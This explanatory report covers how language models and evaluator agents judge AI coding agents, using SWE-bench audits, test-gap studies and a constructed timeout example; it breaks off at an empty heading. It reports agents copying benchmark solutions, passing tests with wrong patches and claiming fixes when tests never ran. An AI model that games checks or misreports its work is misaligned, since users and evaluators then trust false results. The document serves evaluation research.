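# Using language models to evaluate the actions of AI agents: what the evaluator needs to see

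## How a language model is set up to judge an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools. It can run commands, edit files, query a database or click through a website, and it chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. People can judge the agent's work, but they are slow. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts graded three coding agents on 55 programming projects. They spent about 58 hours on their first verdicts and another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. Developers therefore give much of the grading to a second language model, and use its verdicts to compare agents, reward them during training and choose runs to train on.

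The second model, called the evaluator in this report, can be either a judge or an evaluator agent. A judge reaches its verdict from a fixed text and cannot gather more information, while an evaluator agent uses its own tools to gather evidence before it decides.

### One run of a coding agent

Suppose the owner of a small web application writes to a coding agent: "The login page accepts an empty password. Please fix it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request, and other agents work in much the same way. The program around the model puts the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a tool call or a message to the user. If the model calls a tool, the program runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

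In the login case, the model might search the source files for the word "password", open the file it finds, and add two lines to a function named `check_password` so that it returns "false" for an empty string. The model then runs the login tests, which pass. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of making another tool call: "The login page now rejects empty passwords." The trajectory is the full record, in order, of messages, tool calls and results, and it can contain hundreds of calls.

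As Bolin points out, the output of such a run is not limited to the closing message, because the agent has changed files along the way. An evaluator of the login fix could look at any of four things:

- the final reply, which is the message to the user;
- the steps, meaning what the agent read, changed and tested, and in what order;
- the end state, which is the condition of the repository (the project's files) when the agent stops;
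- the side effects, meaning changes and consequences that nobody asked for.

Suppose the login fix has a side effect. The page where invited users open their accounts also calls `check_password`, and passes it an empty string because those users have not chosen a password yet. Since the edit, they cannot open their accounts.

An agent's final reply, the end state, its steps and its side effects can each be fine while another is wrong. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A bad step can also leave no trace in the reply or the end state. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.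 The customer gets the same money and the same message either way. Side effects also need their own question. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs of web-browsing agents, and asked separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause unintended harm. An agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one is marked as having side effects, whether or not it is judged successful.

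### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a task, which defines what the agent has to do and what counts as success. Anthropic suggests that a task is good enough when two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt. Many tasks don't meet this standard. For example, if the user asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one folder, a competent agent can fail by saving the script somewhere else.

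The packet is the text that the judge receives. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write it as p ⊕ r ⊕ q, where p is the programming task, r is the response being judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ is whatever formatting joins them into one prompt. For a chatbot, r is the answer, but for an agent, someone must choose how to turn a long trajectory into text. Lù and colleagues note that the choices range from a bare list of actions to a summary by another language model.

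Most packets also contain a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the login fix, the criteria might be that the page rejects empty passwords, every other kind of user can still log in, and the edit changes no unrelated code.

The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, or something more detailed. One judge that Lù and colleagues tested rates a run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied judges of agents that work in electronic health records. Each judge returned a flag for "unsafe", its confidence, the step where the run went wrong and the type of error.

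Aggregation turns several verdicts into one result. Anthropic describes a login bug much like the one above and applies five kinds of check to the fix: tests with an empty and a missing password; a language model that grades code quality against a rubric; automatic code-analysis tools; a check of whether the security log recorded a blocked attempt; and a check of whether the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests. The developer can require every check to pass, add up weighted scores and set a threshold, or combine the two. If every check must pass, one mistaken check rejects a good fix, while a weighted sum can let tidy code make up for a failed security test. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so developers often run a task several times. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

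### Scoring one result or comparing two

The method comes from grading chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could judge which chatbot people would prefer on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

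Zheng and colleagues had their judge either grade a single answer or pick the better of two. A comparison brings out small differences that two separate scores may miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten systems already make 45. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and the other models they tried did worse. To correct for this, they asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

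Later studies disagree about whether comparison or separate scoring works better. Jiang and colleagues had language models judge programs without running them and found comparison more accurate, although changing the order of the programs could still shift accuracy substantially. *CriterAlign* (2026) similarly reports that, for predicting which of two programs people prefer, scoring each one against a list of criteria can do worse than one direct comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, however, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found separate scoring more stable. They took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the pair judged again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases with comparison but only 9% with separate scoring. When the answers were designed to be equal in quality, the judges declared a tie in 2% to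 7% of comparisons but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because comparison makes a judge sensitive to small differences, whether real or cosmetic. Each pair in the study by Jiang and colleagues had one program that passed all its tests and one that did not, so there was always a real difference to find. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work usually has only one result, and choosing the better of two login fixes doesn't show that it works. Studies of agent evaluation therefore tend to have the judge score single runs.

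### From a fixed packet to a search for evidence

Even with chatbots, the verdict depended on what the judge was given. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced them to 3.

A language model is more likely to miss relevant evidence when it judges an agent, because much of an agent's work sits in files and databases that the model may not be shown. Zhuge and colleagues objected to grading agents only on final outcomes, which they likened to assessing a student by multiple choice. They proposed using an agent as the evaluator. On their programming projects, the evaluator agent matched the experts' consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ordinary language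 model judge.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define both kinds of evaluator formally. For a judge the definition is one line:

```
y = J(x, C)
```

Here x is the object under judgment, C is the context that comes with it (the request, a rubric, perhaps a reference solution), J is the judge and y is the verdict. For the login fix, x could be the agent's final reply and the diff, which lists the lines the agent added, removed or changed. C could be the user's request, the three-line rubric and the output of the login tests. The judge sees two sensible new lines and passing tests, so it approves the fix. Nothing in x or C mentions the invitation page. The same judge might well have noticed the problem if it had been given that page's code, but whoever chose what to include would have had to suspect the problem beforehand.

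An evaluator agent repeats a loop before it reaches a verdict:

```
a_t ~ π(· | s_t)              choose a check
o_t = Ω(a_t)                  observe the result
s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)    update the findings
y = g(s_T)                    give the verdict
```

The letter t counts the rounds. The findings so far are s_t, and at the start s_0 holds only the object and any context supplied with it. The evaluator uses the policy π to choose the next check, a_t, based on those findings. The sign ~ means that the policy draws the check from a range of possible ones, so another run may go differently. Ω is whatever carries out the check, such as a search tool or a command line, and o_t is the result. The update u adds o_t to the findings. The evaluation stops at round T, and g turns the final findings into the verdict y.

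In the login fix example, s_0 holds the request and the diff. The evaluator agent first searches the repository for every call to `check_password` and finds them in the login page and the invitation page. It opens the invitation page and finds the empty string. It then creates an invited test user, follows the link and gets an error. After three rounds its findings contain a reproducible failure, and the verdict is "fail". The loop doesn't guarantee this result, because an evaluator agent that never searches for callers will pass the fix, as the judge did.

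The survey's category is broader than the word "agent" suggests. A fixed procedure that always runs the tests and uses the output in its verdict qualifies, even though the evaluator makes no choices. Two judges that revise their views after reading each other's critiques also qualify, even if neither opens a file. Several judges who score the same packet independently and then vote do not qualify, because voting adds no check. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label whether the evaluator inspected the end state, and You and colleagues found the gains from such systems uneven.

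### Counting the evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong or inadequate result, as the plain judge did with the login fix, and a false rejection when it fails a good one. To count both, researchers need runs whose true quality they already know, either because experts labeled the runs or because the researchers planted errors in them. The counts below, for 100 runs of a coding agent, are invented.

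| | Evaluator passes the run | Evaluator fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Bad run | 18 (false acceptances) | 22 | 40 |

Precision is the share of the runs the evaluator picked out that were correct picks. Recall is the share of the runs it should have picked out that it did pick out. If "picked out" means passed, the evaluator passed 72 runs, of which 54 were good, so precision is 54/72, or 0.75. There were 60 good runs in total, so recall is 54/60, or 0.90. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high, and is 0.82 here.

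An evaluator can have high precision but low recall, or the reverse. In the experiments of Lù and colleagues, the hand-written rules that web benchmarks normally use had a precision of 84% and a recall of 56%. Runs that the rules passed had usually succeeded, but the rules missed nearly half of the successful runs. A GPT-4o judge had a precision of 70% and a recall of 83%. Which is better depends on the use. Lù and colleagues put precision first because they had training in mind, where every false acceptance adds a failed run to the examples that a model learns from.

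All of these figures change if the evaluator's job is to pick out bad runs. With the same 100 runs and the same verdicts, precision becomes 22 out of 28, or 0.79, recall falls to 22 out of 40, or 0.55, and F1 drops to 0.65. Published studies use both conventions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, label a successful run 1 and a failed run 0, so a false positive is a failed run judged successful. Ghafouri and Mohammadi count a detected fault as the positive, so a false positive is a false alarm about a sound run. Lù and colleagues use both conventions in a single table, where one judge has a precision of 61.5% for success and 7.2% for side effects, so about 93% of its warnings about side effects were wrong by the experts' labels.

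Precision and F1 also depend on how common faults are. Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test contain a planted fault. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, for a precision of about 0.85. If only 5% of runs were faulty, as might be the case in everyday use, the same judge's precision would be 0.09. A smaller model in the same test flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean runs. Its F1 was still 0.85, even though it did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

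## What passing unit tests show about a code edit

The standard way to grade a coding agent is with unit tests rather than a language model. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the login fix, a unit test might submit an empty password and check that the application refuses it.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

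Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark of this kind, *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers review and then merge or reject. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests, and ended up with 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It doesn't get the tests or the human fix, which serves as the reference patch.

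To prepare a task, the researchers ran the tests without the reference patch and then with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called "fail-to-pass", and they check whether an edit solves the issue. Tests that passed both times are called "pass-to-pass", and they check whether an edit breaks something that used to work. Grading an agent's patch then takes five steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state before the human fix and install it.
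2. Add the tests from the human pull request.
3. Apply the agent's patch.
4. Run the tests and record which ones pass.
5. Mark the task "resolved" if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test has passed.

A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a test that produces no result counts as failed. For the login fix, the fail-to-pass test would submit an empty password, and the pass-to-pass tests might submit a correct password and a wrong one. The agent's two new lines pass all three tests, so the task counts as resolved even though invited users are locked out.

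METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes in its August 2025 *Research Update* that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the tests run in a container, an isolated software environment that keeps results consistent across computers. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone can sway language model judges, but the agent's closing message never reaches the SWE-bench grader, because a submission consists of a task number, the model's name and the patch.

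### Incomplete patches that pass

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, and have no reason to think about all the other fixes someone might have written. In 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has solved the issue.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks for a change in the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, takes that output and reverses the escaping. The human developer updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`. In simplified form, the tests look like this:

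```python
# The project's own test: both patches pass
assert escape(text) == expected_text

# A test that Li and colleagues added: Trae's patch fails
assert urlize(link) == expected_link
```

The login fix has the same fault: other code depended on the function that the agent changed.

Li and colleagues looked for gaps like this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. They altered each reference patch to make it slightly wrong, for instance by making a condition always false, and ran the official tests. On 77% of the tasks, at least one altered patch passed every test. That figure may be too high, because a language model helped decide which alterations changed the program's behavior, and the researchers obtained usable new tests for only 211 of the 500 tasks. In a sample of the gaps that they examined by hand, the most common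 cause was that the tests covered too few inputs. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the test used numbers that give the same result whether the program rounds them or cuts off the decimals.

The researchers then ran their new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and about 9% of the patches that had passed the official tests failed the new ones. The researchers read 66 of the newly rejected patches and found almost no unfair rejections.

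Other estimates are higher. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three earlier agents and estimated that about 11% of the patches that passed were wrong. Wrong patches passed partly because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also wrote new tests to compare each patch with the reference patch, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from it. Not every difference is a mistake. They checked 77 of these differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong.

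The highest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

None of these counts is complete. Li and colleagues also tried an older tool for adding tests on patches from their ten agents. It rejected 129 patches and theirs rejected 329, but only 14 patches were rejected by both. The counts suggest that about one in ten passing patches on this benchmark is wrong, but the true share could well be one in five or more.

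### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject good work. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which can also draw diagrams of a program. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human developer solved this with a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the test file imports it:

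```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation

# Result for a patch that uses any other name:
# ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation'
```

An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function, or with no new function, fails before the tests check any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks with this kind of naming problem, but this task remained. The same problem arises when a test requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't give.

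In other tasks, the tests check features that the task description doesn't ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks. In the new audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The tests enforced details of one particular solution in 35.5% and checked for features the task description did not mention in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other problems.

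OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark.

An agent that remembers the human solution can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting the scores and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

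### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Even a fair and thorough test checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and its own tests.

METR's August 2025 study compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it could be merged, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as written.

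Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in code quality. One also had a fault in its core function that the human-written tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These are rough judgments about very few patches, by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, while a small company's internal script might need no documentation.

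In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with four real maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, as they would in their normal work, and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. In the main comparison, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

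Maintainers can disagree with one another, and standards change over time, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers this. They accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. As an invented example, suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 27%. The corrected merge rate is 27 / 0.68, or about 40%, so the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 33 percentage points to 20.

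The corrected gap averaged 24.2 percentage points across the five models (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 without the correction. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The correction assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches about as often as they rejected these human ones, which the study could not check directly. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

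For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- the patch did not solve the issue, or had bugs;
- it broke other code;
- the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The first two reasons describe errors that better tests could have caught, while the third is mostly about qualities that unit tests don't measure. The mix of reasons differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of fully acceptable patches barely rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the earlier model fell short only on code quality with the later one. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

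METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a maintainer comments. The maintainers also could not run the automatic checks that usually accompany a pull request, though they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the comparison more favorable to the agents than the 2025 one. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the size of the gap may have changed.

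The study also offers a little evidence about false rejections. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4%, because OpenAI had selected tasks that a model kept failing, METR's sample was small and not random, and the two organizations asked different questions. A patch can solve the issue, fail the tests because of an unstated function name, and still be too untidy for a maintainer to merge.

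### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro uses the same method as its predecessor, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026.

An automatic filter first read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, investigator agents built on Codex examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The agents could open files in the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. Access to the repository mattered because an instruction that looks vague on its own may be clear from the surrounding code. An investigator that sees only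 the instruction can't tell whether the code makes the requirement clear or whether no one could have guessed it.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before reading the filter's analysis, and they sent disagreements for further review.

The review with agents found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories:

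- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the instructions don't mention.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

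An earlier and less formal audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. It used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and often found tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task had a test that only a wrong program could pass. The feature was an "is not one of" condition, and the test applied it to the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The correct answer is "true", but the test expected "false" because of a mistake that the original developers fixed only later.

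OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. METR had to exclude several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. The tests can't detect copying, since a copied patch and an original one produce the same results.

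In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the tasks known to be sound.

### Better tests

Most of these failures come from reusing tests that developers wrote for another purpose, and these tests can be improved. Using harder tasks doesn't by itself make the tests more reliable. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by about 16 percentage points, slightly more than they did on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

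Added tests can be too strict, because whoever writes them usually works from the reference patch. Yu and colleagues first produced tests that depended on details of that patch in 53 of 500 tasks, and had to find and correct them by hand. Some of the remaining cases are debatable. One Django issue is about changing how the program passes along a database password. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the project's only test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, and the program would crash on such a password. But the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and another reviewer might call the new test too strict.

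Li and colleagues guarded against this automatically. They rewrote each reference patch without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables, and threw out any new test that the rewritten patch failed. This check and another by a language model removed 23% of the candidate tests.

Newer benchmarks check their tests before using them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that practicing engineers wrote for the benchmark. Each task's grader must give full marks to the reference patch and zero to both the untouched repository and an edit that does nothing. For nearly half the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify other patches, including a valid alternative, a lazy attempt and an incorrect one designed to pass. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes a different approach to hidden names, using an agent that follows experts' instructions to write tests that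 fit each submitted solution. This keeps a good patch from failing over a function name, but the grading now depends partly on a language model's choices and is less repeatable than with fixed tests.

A fixed test is still the better choice when someone can state a requirement exactly. It applies the same standard to every patch, is unaffected by how confident the agent sounds, and produces failures that a developer can reproduce. Most of the criteria in Pigott's graders are still executable for this or similar reasons. A language model is more useful for assessing things like the quality of documentation, which METR gives as an example of something hard to test automatically. It can also help find unwritten requirements, such as the one that the login fix broke.

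## When the agent cannot see what its edit changed

A coding agent edits a file by sending a command to a tool, and it sees only what the tool returns. If the tool returns just "success", the agent has confirmation that an edit took place but can't see what the file now contains. Its closing message then describes the edit it tried to make. If the actual edit was different, an evaluator that relies on this message can repeat the error.

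There are three gaps in what an agent may observe:

- It may not see the resulting file.
- It may not see the program run.
- It may not see the effect on a user or another system.

Many edit tools search a file for old text that the agent supplies and replace it with the agent's new text. Agents often get spaces or indentation slightly wrong, so some tools accept near matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one with nine ways of matching, starting with an exact match. Accepting looser matches avoids many failed edits but makes it less certain that the tool changed the lines the agent intended.

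A file can also change after the agent has read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an online shop with free shipping on orders of 100 or more. The agent reads this figure in a settings file, and someone then lowers it to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent wrongly says no. The researchers also built 40 tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. Three recent models answered 15, 20 and 24 of them correctly, but all three answered all 40 correctly when the files stayed the same.

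An agent may read the current file and still not know what the program does with it. It may have no working installation of the program, or no browser to display the web page it is editing. A button covered by an image looks normal in the code. Effects on users and other systems are even harder to observe, because the live service often runs on a computer the agent can't reach. In the login fix, the agent saw the login tests pass but never saw an invited user try to open an account.

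### A constructed example: the wrong timeout

Here is an invented example. Users of a web application complain that large reports fail to download. The server gives up after 30 seconds, and the agent means to raise this limit, called a timeout, to 60. The same line occurs twice in the settings file:

```python
DEFAULTS = {
    "report_timeout": 30,
}

PRODUCTION = {
    "report_timeout": 30,
}
```

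The live server uses `PRODUCTION`. Developers' own computers and the tests use `DEFAULTS`. The agent asks the edit tool to replace 30 with 60 in the `report_timeout` line, and the tool changes the first match and returns "success". The agent then writes a unit test:

```python
def test_report_timeout():
    assert load_settings()["report_timeout"] == 60
```

During tests, `load_settings` returns `DEFAULTS`, so the test passes. The agent tells the user it has fixed the problem, but downloads on the live server still fail after 30 seconds.

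| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool message | The tool replaced some text | Which of the two lines changed |
| Unit test | The settings used in tests now contain 60 | Which settings the live server uses |
| Diff | The changed line is under `DEFAULTS` | Whether the live server uses `DEFAULTS` |
| Running program with the live settings | A 45-second report still fails after 30 seconds | Why it fails |

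The diff helps only a reader who knows which settings the live server uses. It usually shows a few lines around each change, so in a longer file the name `DEFAULTS` might not appear. Running the program can also mislead, because a developer's computer uses `DEFAULTS`, and the 45-second report would download there without trouble.

An edit tool could prevent this mistake by rejecting an edit when the old text occurs more than once. The agent would then have to specify which block it meant, although it could still choose `DEFAULTS` if it believed the live server used those settings.

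*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar real case in Django. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and calling `flush()` should send it at once. In one Django class, `flush()` had no effect. An agent running a Qwen model added a flush to another function, `write()`, instead of fixing `flush()`. The project's test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point, so the patch passed because `write()` now flushed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()`, the patch failed. The patch also caused a crash with output objects that have no flush function, which had worked before.

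An edit can stop the tests from running. In another of Gao's cases, an agent broke a Django function that the test program needed in order to start. Neither of the two requested sets of tests produced a result, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent that misunderstands the task, or the code it has just written, is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this with five language models on programming exercises in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected wrong solutions that failed at most half of the reference tests, and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

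In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that agents chose to run while fixing real bugs, in 643 runs on 110 tasks. They then replayed each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' own fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so they gave no evidence that the bug was gone. For example, if a program formats dates wrongly for some countries and the agent tests only that the output is text, the test passes both before and after the fix. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch with only checks of this kind to support it.

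The timeout test does better by this measure because it fails on the old settings file and passes on the new one, but it would also fail on the correct fix, which changes `PRODUCTION` and leaves `DEFAULTS` at 30. Xu and Wu also found that of the 1,377 checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% failed on the developers' fix. Such a check isn't testing only for the bug, but the patch may still be correct, because the check may depend on a harmless detail of the agent's solution.

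Other studies compare agents' own tests with hidden ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend software in stages. When an agent's last test of a stage passed, its work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, but only 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. Task difficulty may explain some of that difference. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the success rate averaged 52.9% when the agent's last test passed and 47.9% when it failed, so the agent's own test result was barely informative about whether its work was correct.

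Running tests from the project's own suite helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of one Qwen model. The patch failed the hidden tests in 40% of cases where the agent had run only its own script, and in 28% of cases where it had run the file or module that contains the hidden tests. Developers' tests also have gaps, as the benchmark audits showed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a test no longer counts as unseen evidence once the agent has used its result to revise the patch.

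### Bugs that were already fixed

Agents also skip checks before they edit. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference patch to each repository, and then gave agents the original issue, which described a bug that no longer existed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could add tests or documentation without penalty. Across five models, agents made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

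In the main version of the experiment, the agent had a working installation of the project and its git history, whose latest commit was the fix. When the researchers removed both, the share of tasks that the agent correctly left alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Because they were removed together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more.

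The researchers also had a language model label the steps in each run, with moderate accuracy (80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against human labels). When the prompt contained only the issue, agents that correctly left the code alone looked for the git history and tried to reproduce the bug substantially less often in the stripped-down version. A longer prompt told agents to reproduce the bug first, and to report back without changing anything if it was gone. With that prompt, the share that tried to reproduce the bug before editing was nearly the same with the history and installation (81.4%) as without them (82.8%). Agents could still install the software themselves, and an explicit instruction seems to have been enough to keep them checking.

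An agent sometimes edited the code even after seeing that the bug was gone. With a prompt to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 recognized that there was nothing to fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the prompt also allowed it to make no changes, the model left the code alone in 80.5% of runs.

This permission also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. When the researchers applied an incorrect patch instead of the reference patch, the agent should have continued the repair. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks with only the issue as a prompt, and in 81.3% with the longer prompt. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Perhaps the agents tried the case described in the issue, saw it work, and stopped before reaching the part that was still broken.

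### Reports that do not match the files

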